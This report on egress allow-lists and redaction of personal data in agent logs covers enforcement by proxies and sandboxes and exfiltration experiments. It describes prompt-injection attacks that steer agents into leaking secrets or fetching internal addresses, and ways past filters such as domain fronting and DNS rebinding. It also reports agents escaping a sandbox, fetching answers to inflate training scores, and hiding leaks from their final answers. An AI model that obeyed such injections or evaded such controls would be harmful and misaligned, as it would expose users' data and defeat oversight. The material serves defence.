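# Network egress allow-lists and redaction of personal data in logs as safeguards for AI agents

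## What are these two safeguards, and which risks are they meant to reduce?

An egress allow-list is a list of the only outside network destinations that an AI agent may contact. Egress is network traffic that leaves the environment in which the agent runs. A program outside the agent's control blocks requests to any destination not on the list, which limits where data can go during a run. Redaction removes personal data from a record or replaces it with a placeholder. Organisations that run agents redact the agents' logs, which accumulate names, addresses and account details, to limit what personal data remains in them after a run.

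Network administrators filtered outbound traffic and hospitals removed names from records long before AI agents existed. Agents increase the risks because a language model chooses its next action partly based on text written by strangers. Neither safeguard prevents such text from misleading the agent.

### What an agent does in one run

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a web fetcher or a database connection. The model only produces text, which can include requests to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces more text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool request.

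OpenAI's *Tracing*, part of its developer documentation, describes a recorded run that began with a user's message and lasted 1 minute 37 seconds. The main agent gave parts of the job to two subagents, one of which ran a command while the other fetched documents. The run included 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. It used 252,468 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and only 2,699 of them were output. The other 99 per cent was input, some of it repeated at each step. An agent reads far more than it writes, and its operator often has no control over who wrote what it reads.

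Data also leaves during a run. If the model sits on a provider's servers, each step sends the model's input there. A call to an outside tool sends its arguments to that tool. Even fetching a web page sends data, because the requested address goes to the site that hosts the page and can contain more than the page's name.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. If the model obeys, the candidate has given it an order without having access to the system. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the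 attacker plants the text in material that the system later reads.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attack almost thirty years old, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which stop the database from ever interpreting the user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they predict each token from all the text so far without separating instructions from data. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

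An egress allow-list checks each network destination against a list of permitted ones, and no wording in a prompt changes the result.

Better training makes prompt injection harder, but some attacks still succeed. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026, reports benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.7, a model since superseded. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 5 or 6 per cent when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. These rates are low, but an agent that works all day reads a lot of outside text. At 0.1 per cent, a thousand separate attempts would produce about one success on average.

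What a successful injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Exfiltration is the transfer of data to someone who should not have it. The danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent that cannot send data out may still obey an attacker, but the attacker receives nothing. If the agent has no private data, there is nothing to take. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, gives the example of GitHub's official connector for AI tools, which supplied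 all three capabilities by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, see private code repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code.

Willison's post lists similar findings for more than a dozen products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. They could not make the model immune to instructions in content, so they removed the part of the trifecta they could control. This is decent evidence that the outbound channel is the practical place to intervene, although each fix closed only one leak in one product.

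Outbound network access is also usually what an operator can restrict with the least loss of function. A support agent is useless if it cannot see customer records or read customers' messages, but it may need to reach only a handful of outside destinations. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists network egress controls first among the measures that its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers mandatory against indirect prompt injection. According to the team, blocking access to arbitrary sites prevents an attacker from taking data out or opening a remote connection into the machine, unless the attacker has a further exploit.

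### Three sources of risk

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse includes malice and also carelessness, such as telling the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. For example, Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach) to finish a task. External attackers use prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the agent.

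An allow-list can help with all three, because it works regardless of the reason for a request. In February 2026, Anthropic tested a case between user misuse and outside attack. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. The defences trained into the model work by detecting departures from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work in such a case, namely egress controls that block the request whatever its purpose and file restrictions that stop the agent from reading the credentials.

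The exercise also shows that a trusted user can paste in untrusted content even when the operator has cut off web pages and incoming email. An operator relying on a simple reading of the trifecta might overlook this.

An allow-list does not address many risks. An agent may delete the wrong records or issue refunds it should not, all within the permitted systems. A malicious user who already has the data can take it out without the agent's help. An attacker can also target the software that the allow-list depends on.

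An alternative to an allow-list is to have a person approve the agent's network requests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends approval checkpoints for actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, including network egress. Anthropic's usage data gives some reason to doubt that people review such requests carefully. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. With an allow-list, somebody makes most of those decisions once, in advance, and presumably with more care.

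Redaction reduces the personal data exposed to anyone who later gets hold of the logs, such as an employee who browses them out of curiosity or an intruder who breaks into the system that stores them. It doesn't address any of the three causes, because a misused, misbehaving or hijacked agent behaves the same with or without it. Redaction matters even when every run goes well, since an agent that does its job perfectly can still leave a customer's home address in the log.

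### Logs, traces, personal data and secrets

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". A trace is a more specific, structured record of one agent run, with its prompts, tool calls, tool results and outputs. OpenAI's traces also include each step's duration, status and any error. OpenAI turns tracing on by default for new sessions.

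OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open standard for records of agent runs, separates facts about a run from its content. The ordinary record includes the agent's name, the model and the number of tokens. Recording the model's input and output messages is opt-in, and the standard includes a warning that they are "likely to contain sensitive information including user/PII data". PII stands for personally identifiable information, which this report treats as another name for personal data.

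The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data broadly, in Article 4(1) of the chapter *General provisions*, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person is identifiable if someone could work out who they are, directly or indirectly, from details such as a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier or factors specific to their physical, economic or social identity. *What is personal data?*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives names, addresses and health records as clear examples but says the status of some data is unclear. A log can therefore hold personal data without containing any names, which makes redaction harder than searching for names. The definition seems fairly stable. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*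 that the member states had agreed to keep it in their position on a pending reform of the GDPR, though they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

Secrets are a separate category of data that give access to whoever holds them, such as passwords, API keys (strings that let one program use another's services) and SSH keys (which allow remote login to another machine). NVIDIA's team notes that developers' machines commonly contain many secrets, and that an agent often inherits them without needing them for its task. An organisation can cancel and replace a leaked key, but it cannot replace a customer's date of birth or medical history. The best protection for a secret is to keep it from the agent, so that the agent has no secret to send. This is rarely possible with personal data, because the agent needs it for its work.

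Security advice favours recording more of this. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input, output and tool use. ASD's ACSC and its partners call for comprehensive logs of live behaviour and for operators to monitor user prompts, tool calls and internal reasoning. But a full log creates another collection of sensitive data, and the ACSC and its partners also warn that agent systems are already attractive targets because they gather user information, company documents and secrets in one place.

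Logs also cannot replace the allow-list. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. An investigator who reads it later may find nothing that looks wrong.

### A support agent as a running example

The rest of the discussion uses an imaginary example in which an online retailer runs a customer-support agent with three tools. The first reads a customer table of names, email addresses, postal addresses and past orders. The second fetches web pages, mostly parcel carriers' tracking pages and manufacturers' manuals. The third writes to the ticket system the retailer uses to handle complaints. The retailer sends the agent's traces to an outside monitoring service, which its engineers use to investigate failures.

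In an ordinary run, a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The agent looks up the customer's row in the table, fetches the tracking page and writes a reply in the ticket. The trace of the run contains the customer's message, the row, the text of the tracking page and the reply.

The agent has the whole trifecta. Suppose that a page it fetches contains a hidden instruction to send customer records to an attacker's address, and the agent complies. The records would leave unless an allow-list blocked the request. Methods of enforcing such a list differ in what they check. In this example, the agent's requests pass through an egress proxy, a program outside its control, which refuses the request because the attacker's address is not on the list. However, the agent has still read the records, and the trace may now contain both the rows and the contents of the refused request. The retailer's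 engineers will want that evidence, but it is also another copy of the data the attacker wanted.

That copy then goes to the monitoring service, which is also an outbound destination. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* describes how agents built with OpenAI's software send their traces to OpenAI by default, and how a few lines of code send them to Grafana's service instead. The data these services receive depends on their settings. In versions of its software before 3.0, Sentry, another monitoring company, treated the inputs and outputs of models and tools as personal data and left them out unless the developer chose to include them.

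If the retailer's traces pass through the egress proxy, they reach the monitoring service only if that service is on the allow-list. If they leave by another route, the allow-list does not apply to them. Either way, the allow-list does not keep customer data out of the traces. Whether they contain customer data depends on what the retailer records and what it redacts before the traces leave its own systems. Redaction can also happen at several later points.

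## How is an egress allow-list enforced?

An allow-list works only if a program checks requests against it and can block them. That program can be the tool's own code, the operating-system sandbox around the tool, an egress proxy, a firewall, or the network policy of a cluster of machines. Each has different information about the same request. A tool's code has the full web address, for instance, while a firewall usually has only a numeric address and a port. Working designs therefore tend to use one control to block all direct routes to the internet and another to decide what may use the one remaining route.

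### One request, step by step

Suppose the retailer's support agent needs to open a parcel carrier's tracking page. The model writes a tool call containing the page's address. The software that runs the tool has the full address, including the path and anything after a question mark, and can refuse the call before any data leaves. But this check covers only that tool. If the agent also has a shell, a harmless-looking command may start other programs that choose their own destinations.

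The check also has to be in code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-ticket assistant with one tool that fetches web addresses. In one version, they put the allow-list in the model's instructions and told it to refuse all other addresses. This stopped the attacks they typed directly into the chat on all seven models they tested. They then planted an instruction in a stored review, which the assistant read while helping an innocent user. Six models did not comply, but Llama 3.3 70B fetched an unlisted internal address in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 without the list in its instructions. The ten trials ran in one conversation, so they aren't independent, but they show that a model can fetch an address that its instructions forbid.

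Next, a process on the machine tries to open a connection. The operating system can identify the process and the numeric address and port it is trying to reach, but not the web page it is requesting. It can also apply the same limits to any program that the process starts. The operating system is most useful for leaving the process only one way out. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux runs shell commands in a separate network namespace (an isolated set of network connections) with no link to the real network. A Unix domain socket, a local channel between programs, connects the sandbox to a proxy outside it.

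Programs inside the sandbox find the proxy through environment variables. Programs that ignore those variables, including most database drivers, can't connect to any host, even a permitted one. This is inconvenient, but it means a program can't bypass the allow-list by ignoring the proxy.

The domain name system (DNS) then has to translate the carrier's host name into a numeric address. If the agent's process does this lookup itself, the name can reach outside servers, so the lookup is also outbound traffic. If the proxy does the lookup, the process needs no DNS access. The proxy can then also check whether the name leads to a public address or to a machine on the internal network, although the DNS answer can change a moment later.

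For an encrypted (HTTPS) page, the program first sends the proxy a request to connect to a host name and port, and everything afterwards travels through an encrypted tunnel. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the tunnel can check the name and port and measure how much data passes, but it can't read the path, the method (such as GET to retrieve data or POST to submit it) or the content.

The proxy checks what it can read of a request against its rules. Under a default-deny policy, it blocks any request that no rule permits. The same entry can match different hosts in different products. In GitHub's Copilot, an entry for a domain also permits all its subdomains. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a plain host name matches only itself, and an entry that starts with "*." matches the subdomains but not the domain itself. An administrator who copies a list from one product to the other may permit more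 or less than intended.

If a rule permits the request, the proxy should connect to the numeric address it has already checked instead of looking the name up again. A filter that reads only host names also relies on the name the program supplies. Because many sites can share the same servers, the encrypted part of a request may name a different site from the one the proxy approved. Anthropic lists this technique, called domain fronting, among the limits of Claude Code's default proxy.

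The server may respond with a redirect to another address. If a tool checks only the first address and lets its web library follow redirects, it will contact the second one unchecked. If the only route out is through a proxy, following a redirect to another host requires a new connection, which the proxy also checks. A redirect to another path on the same host stays inside the encrypted tunnel, so the proxy can check it only by decrypting the traffic.

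An egress allow-list does not apply to the content of the page that comes back, and a page from a permitted site may contain a hidden instruction. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, through proxies that can also inspect what tools return before the model reads it. This inspection is a separate defence that relies on a classifier's judgement.

### Where to put the check

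| Place | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool code | Full address, method and content of its own requests | Requests from other tools and programs |
| Operating-system sandbox | Process, numeric address and port, including for child processes | Host names, paths and content; tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Egress proxy | Host name and port; with decryption, also path, method, headers and content | Traffic with another route out |
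| Firewall | Numeric address and port, for a whole machine or network | Which site or page a shared address serves |
| Cluster network policy | Which workload is sending, numeric address and port; in some systems also host name | Paths, methods and content |

Traditional firewall rules are too coarse to enforce an egress allow-list because they filter by IP address, which doesn't reliably identify a service. A large service may use many addresses and change them without notice, so a list of addresses soon blocks something the agent needs. A hosting company may also serve many unrelated sites from one address, so a rule that permits one site permits the others too.

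Some firewalls work around this by looking up the IP addresses of permitted names and creating rules for those addresses, which need regular refreshing. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes its example Codex container, which includes an allow-list firewall, as a starting point. Anyone who relies on the container for isolation should also protect against changing DNS answers, for example by refreshing the rules as DNS records expire.

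IP rules are still useful for coarser restrictions, such as blocking every outbound connection that doesn't go to the proxy and preventing an agent from reaching internal networks.

### What decryption adds

To read an encrypted request, the proxy has to take the server's place in the connection. It presents its own certificate instead of the carrier's, which programs in the sandbox accept only if the operator has configured them to trust it. The proxy then decrypts the request, applies the rules, and opens a second encrypted connection to the carrier's server.

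An allow-list can permit part of a site if its rules match paths as well as hostnames. Allowing a code-hosting service by hostname allows every project on it, including an attacker's, and Anthropic warns that permitting a domain as broad as github.com can enable exfiltration. A path rule can limit the agent to one project. GitHub lets Copilot administrators enter either a domain or a web address with a path, and the web address permits only that path and those below it.

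Rules about HTTP methods can limit an agent to retrieving data. Codex can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for reading. The method of an HTTPS request is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt the request to apply this restriction. If the proxy can't decrypt it, it blocks the connection, according to *codex-network-proxy*, OpenAI's technical notes for the program. Even with this restriction, a request can send data out, because the address of a GET request can contain data.

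A decrypting proxy can also check credentials. A rule that checks only the host can't distinguish between a service's customers, so an agent allowed to contact a storage service may be able to upload data to anyone's account there. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic added a decrypting proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's own service only if they carry the token issued for the current session, and rejects requests that use another account's key.

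A proxy can keep the real credential away from the agent. Claude Code has an option that gives commands a placeholder instead of the real credential, which the proxy substitutes on requests to permitted hosts. If the operator forgets to turn on decryption, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but no secret leaks. Codex's proxy can also replace an authorisation header with its own.

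Codex's rules for decrypted traffic can match a request's method, path, query and headers, but not yet its body. Anthropic's decryption option is still experimental and adds no content filtering. Decryption also creates a security risk, because the proxy handles the readable text of every request and becomes a valuable target. For the retailer, decryption is probably worth the risk on sites that accept uploads, but less clearly so on a manufacturer's site that only publishes manuals.

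### Internal addresses and changing names

Some numeric addresses need their own rule because services at these addresses often accept requests from any program that can reach them. Loopback addresses such as 127.0.0.1 lead back to the same machine, and private ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8 lead to an organisation's internal network. The link-local address 169.254.169.254 is a cloud metadata endpoint, where a virtual machine can request information about itself, often including temporary credentials.

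An agent may be able to reach internal addresses that an outsider can't. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's application, the administrative interface listened only on the loopback address, but the assistant ran on the same server. When the assistant's instructions contained no allow-list, five of the seven models fetched internal addresses at an attacker's request in at least some trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

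A permitted host name can resolve to an unlisted internal address, either because the DNS records contain a mistake or because an attacker controls them. Default-deny refuses a request that names such an address directly, but it does not stop a request that uses the permitted name, so the proxy also has to check the IP address after the lookup.

Claude Code's proxy refuses to connect to a permitted name that resolves only to local addresses, which include loopback, link-local and the machine's own addresses. It still connects to permitted intranet names that resolve to private ranges. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to. By default, Codex also refuses names that resolve to private ranges, so an operator who needs an internal service has to list its exact IP address. Claude Code's approach is more convenient for a company with internal package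 servers, but it relies more on the company's allow-list and DNS records being correct.

Checking the address after a DNS lookup still leaves a gap if the name can resolve to a different address when the connection opens. Exploiting this gap is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI describes Codex's check as best-effort. Codex refuses the connection if the lookup fails or times out, but to prevent rebinding completely, the proxy would have to connect to the same address it checked. Where hostile DNS is a concern, OpenAI recommends adding a control at a lower layer, such as a firewall.

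### The Avalon-M1 training proxy

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed public designs for enforcing an egress allow-list. The system trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. The main concern was agents fetching answers from the internet, but the same controls apply to exfiltration.

In some environments, the agent had to fix a bug in a public software project. The researchers removed the project's later history from the sandbox because it contained the fix. A later audit found that 24 of 66 sessions in one environment had fetched the project or the proposed fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers could not always turn the network off, because setup had to download projects and install software.

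The agents had administrator rights inside their sandbox, so the researchers trusted nothing in it. They put the egress rules in an outside proxy and in a network policy for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Each sandbox has an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method, followed by presets for common software registries and then a rule that denies everything else. The proxy checks each request inside the encrypted tunnel. It answers a forbidden request with the web error code 403 and a reason, so tools fail at once instead of hanging. It can also log what it would deny without blocking anything, so operators can test a policy before enforcing it.

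The order of the rules matters because a registry can be another route to the same material. The public registry for the Go programming language serves any later version of a project's code, including the version with the fix. For Go tasks, the researchers therefore put the rules that deny the project and its copies before the preset that permits the registry. If the deny rules came after the preset, the registry request would already have been allowed. Codex prevents this mistake by giving deny rules priority wherever they appear, but this means it can't allow a narrow exception to a broad denial.

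Policies can also change during a run. Setup uses a broad policy, and the environment switches to a narrower one before the agent's first command. The switch finishes only after the proxy has closed every connection opened under the broad policy. Otherwise, the agent could use a connection left open to a host that the narrower policy forbids.

### A Kubernetes reference architecture

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, and assumes that an attacker has full control of the agent. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and its network policies set what each pod may communicate with. The design first denies all traffic in both directions. The sample policy then permits the agent's pod to contact only the cluster's DNS service, one model provider's address, and a gateway that checks the agent's tool calls.

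The agent has no direct route to the interface that controls the cluster. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and carry out permitted actions. The gateway can examine a tool call's arguments, so it can let an agent resize a service but block it from shrinking the service to zero. A network policy couldn't tell these two calls apart. Separate sandboxes for code the agent writes usually have no outside access.

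The sample policy lets the agent look up any name, even though it may connect to only one outside host. A pattern that matches only the names the agent needs would be stricter, since lookups can carry data.

Support for host-name rules also depends on the cloud provider. Amazon's built-in network policy for Kubernetes doesn't support them, so operators have to add Cilium, an open-source networking system, or force traffic through a proxy. Microsoft sells the feature as an add-on and notes possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Google includes it in one version of its networking software, with a limit of 50 numeric addresses per host name. Podala Narasimha gives no measurements of the architecture's effectiveness or speed, so the architecture is best read as a careful design that still needs testing.

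### Defaults in three coding agents

The main coding agents have quite different default settings. The following table lists them as given in the vendors' documentation. The MCP servers in the table are programs that provide tools to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

| Product | Default network access | Outside the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Open during setup, off while the agent works | Setup scripts |
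| Codex on a user's machine | Off for commands, with approval needed to use the network | Web search, which has its own setting |
| Claude Code | Sandbox off; once on, an empty list and a request for approval of each new host | Web fetch tool, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically) |
| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with GitHub's recommended list | MCP servers and setup steps |

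Codex in the cloud also removes secrets before the agent starts, so only the setup scripts can use them. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three settings for users who turn on internet access for the agent: an empty allow-list, a preset of about 70 domains for common software dependencies, or unrestricted access. The preset includes github.com, google.com and microsoft.com, so it is convenient but far broader than most single tasks require.

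On a user's own machine, Codex has one setting that gives commands network access and another that applies the domain rules. Turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted access, even if the user has written domain rules. The newer permission profiles, still in beta, have a similar separation, and enabling the network in a profile does not by itself start the proxy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. In an account of how it runs Codex, OpenAI says its policy for its own staff is to permit expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar domains.

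Claude Code can ask for approval when a command needs a host that is not on the allow-list. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, a classifier reviews them, and approval lasts only while that command runs. This keeps access narrow but makes the list depend on a model's judgement. If the operator turns on a strict allow-list, Claude Code refuses all hosts not on it, including these temporary additions. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the user's permission settings, unless the operator disables such retries.

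Copilot's recommended list covers software registries, certificate authorities and sites for downloading browsers. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. The warning gives reviewers evidence, but it also puts the address in another record. GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes changes that let an organisation set the list centrally and stop individual projects from adding to it.

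The gaps in coverage matter most for an agent like the retailer's, which uses tools more than a shell. A filter on shell commands would not restrict the agent's web fetcher. Anthropic advises running the whole agent process inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox to cover everything. A tool on another company's servers would still need separate controls, because its requests start outside the retailer's network.

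### A policy for the support agent

The retailer could put all three tools behind one decrypting proxy. A separate tool server reads the customer database on the internal network, so the agent's policy needs to allow only the carrier, one manufacturer and the ticket system. The software that contacts the model provider and the monitoring service has its own policy. In the rules below, an asterisk stands for any text.

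```text
After lookup: refuse private, loopback and link-local addresses

1. Allow  GET   track.carrier.example   /parcels/*
2. Allow  GET   www.maker.example       /manuals/*
3. Allow  POST  api.tickets.example     /retailer/tickets/*
4. Deny   everything else
```

The proxy would decide five requests as follows.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET a parcel's page at track.carrier.example | Allow | Rule 1 matches host, path and method |
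| GET a page at collector.example, after a hidden instruction | Refuse | No rule names the host |
| POST customer records to the parcel's page at track.carrier.example | Refuse | Rule 1 permits only GET |
| GET a manual from files.cdn.example, after a redirect from www.maker.example | Refuse | No rule names the new host |
| GET a manual from www.maker.example while the name resolves to 169.254.169.254 | Refuse | The address check overrides rule 2 |

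A filter that checked only host names would have allowed the POST to the carrier. The refused request for the manual was legitimate, so someone at the retailer now has to decide whether to allow the file host too. If they do, they should add the narrowest path that works, because other companies may store files on the same host.

The policy can still let the wrong data through. Rule 1 accepts any text after "/parcels/", so requiring the format of a real tracking number would leave less room for other data. Rule 3 lets the agent write to a ticket, but the proxy can't check whether the reply contains the right customer's address or somebody else's, so the ticket tool has to do that.

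### Checking that the block works

A policy can be correct and have no effect because the software that should apply it never started. Zarov and colleagues found a case in their training environments. They had asked agents to build a database server in Rust, and one submission launched a Python program instead. A sandbox should have prevented this, but it couldn't start with the permissions it had, so the grading software silently ran the submission unsandboxed, with administrator rights and access to all files. The sandbox was meant to restrict files and processes, but a network filter can fail in the same way.

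Claude Code has a similar fallback. If its sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, it runs commands without the sandbox by default. An operator can change a setting so that Claude Code exits instead. This is called failing closed, which means that a fault in the safeguard stops the work it was meant to protect.

An operator can test for these faults with probes, which are harmless requests with known correct outcomes. The probes should run before the agent receives any task or untrusted text, and from the same place as the agent's own requests. Anthropic's documentation includes test commands for Claude Code that users should have Claude run, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs any program in its sandbox.

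For the retailer, a useful set of probes would be:

- fetch a permitted tracking page, which should succeed
- fetch a page from an unlisted test site that the retailer owns, which should produce the proxy's 403 refusal
- connect to that site directly, without using the proxy, which should fail
- look up an outside name directly, which should fail
- request the cloud metadata address, which should fail
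- send a POST request to the carrier's permitted path, which the proxy should refuse
- follow a redirect from a permitted test page to the unlisted site, which the proxy should refuse

The permitted request is necessary because the others would also fail if the network were down. The retailer should also check its test site's log, since a request may arrive even if the tool reports an error. It needs to run the probes separately through every tool with network access, because a test of the shell doesn't show what the web fetcher can reach.

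The program that launches the agent should wait for all the probe results and refuse to start the agent if any is wrong, missing or late. This program has to run outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent can't change it. Zarov and colleagues rejected a fail-closed rule for the sandbox used in grading because an agent could have broken the sandbox deliberately to avoid receiving a grade. An agent can't interfere this way with probes that finish before its first command. If the policy changes between setup and the agent's work, the probes have to run after the change so that they test the rules that will apply to the agent.

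## How much exfiltration does an allow-list stop when it is tested?

Probes can show that an allow-list is in force, but not how many leaks it prevents. To measure that, researchers have to get an agent to attempt a leak and check what data reaches the destination. Few have published such experiments. The three most useful are small, and none put a leading commercial model behind an allow-list.

### The Silent Egress experiment

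Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Silent Egress*. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it a tool for making web requests. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The software put the page's text into the model's context (everything the model reads before it responds), which also held a secret. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine check, to send the secret to an attacker's server. Lan and colleagues counted the requests that reached that server, so the results don't depend on what the agent said it had done.

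The tests varied where the instruction appeared (the page's title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 per cent) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. Sending the secret whole worked in 238 of 240 runs. Sending it in pieces worked in 185 of 240, probably because the longer instructions gave a small model more chances to make a mistake.

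In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak. A user would have seen an ordinary summary, and a safety check that reads only final answers would have missed these leaks.

Lan and colleagues then compared defences, running each one 30 times. They tested only one version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the page's body, there were no redirects and the secret was sent in one piece.

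| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiter tags | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Suspicious-address filter | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The hardened system prompt instructed the model to treat web content as data and never follow instructions in it, and the delimiter tags marked the page's text as untrusted. The tags alone had no effect. Adding them to the hardened prompt reduced the number of runs with leaks from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These defences work only if the model follows them, and it failed to do so more than half the time.

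The allow-list did not change the model's behaviour. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the filter blocked every request.

### How far the result goes

The allow-list contained three hosts of an imaginary company and example.com. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no reasonable list would include, so a working filter was certain to block it. The zero result shows that the filter ran and that the agent's requests went through it. Because the rule and the destination never changed, 30 runs provide little more evidence than one. They also provide no evidence about leaks through permitted domains, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge are a problem for real allow-lists.

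A start-up probe can check whether a network block works, without running a model. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training system in which a run fails if any of three blocked cloud metadata addresses responds.

The 88 per cent figure comes from conditions that Lan and colleagues describe as favourable to the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret already in the context. The retailer's support agent would first have to look up the customer records, and the attack could fail at that step. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. That may be true of models that haven't been trained against injection, but attacks succeed much less often against current commercial models, so this training seems to outweigh the effect of size.

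The entropy filter blocked any value in a web address that was longer than 10 characters and had a Shannon entropy above 4.0 bits per character. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are, and randomly generated keys tend to score high. With this filter in place, the agent made no attempts. That is odd, because the filter should have worked like the allow-list, refusing the request after the agent made it.

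Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when such monitoring is active. But the filter ran outside the model, and nothing in their description of it indicates that the model knew it was there. The filter would also have missed the example key that they print, SECRET_API_KEY_12345. This key has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore appear three times each, and 14 other characters appear once, so its entropy is:

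```text
2 × (3/20) × log2(20/3) + 14 × (1/20) × log2(20) ≈ 0.82 + 3.03 = 3.85
```

That is below the threshold of 4.0. If the experiment used a key like this one, the agent's requests should have gone through. An unreported difference in the prompts or a logging fault could explain the zero, but the published results don't show which.

The keyword filter's result has a similar problem. Lan and colleagues attribute its low figure of 23.3 per cent to the model sometimes encoding the secret. An encoded secret would have passed the filter and reached the attacker's server, but nothing reached it. The suspicious-address filter seems to have worked, but one of its rules blocked paths containing the word "collect", which the example attack used.

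The figures for secrets sent in pieces also contain an error. Sensitive data reportedly appeared in the first request in 26.3 per cent of runs, but within the first three requests in only 15.8 per cent. The second figure can't be lower, because the first three requests include the first. The allow-list result is easier to trust because the agent tried to send data out as often as it did with no defence, as it should when the filter is outside the model.

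### Attacks that use permitted destinations

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested attacks that tried to send data to permitted and forbidden destinations. Their agent ran on a local Gemma model, did small software tasks, and could reach two test servers, one approved for status reports and one unauthorised. In each run, the researchers planted a unique string as the secret and checked what the servers received.

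In 14 attack runs without controls, the agent leaked the secret five times, three times to the unauthorised server and twice to the approved one. A guard that checked each request's destination stopped the three leaks to the unauthorised server and allowed the other two. In a larger set of 36 attack runs, the agent leaked the secret six times without controls, twice to the unauthorised server and four times to the approved one. With the guard, it leaked the secret four times. Across both sets, checking the destination reduced the leaks from 11 to 6.

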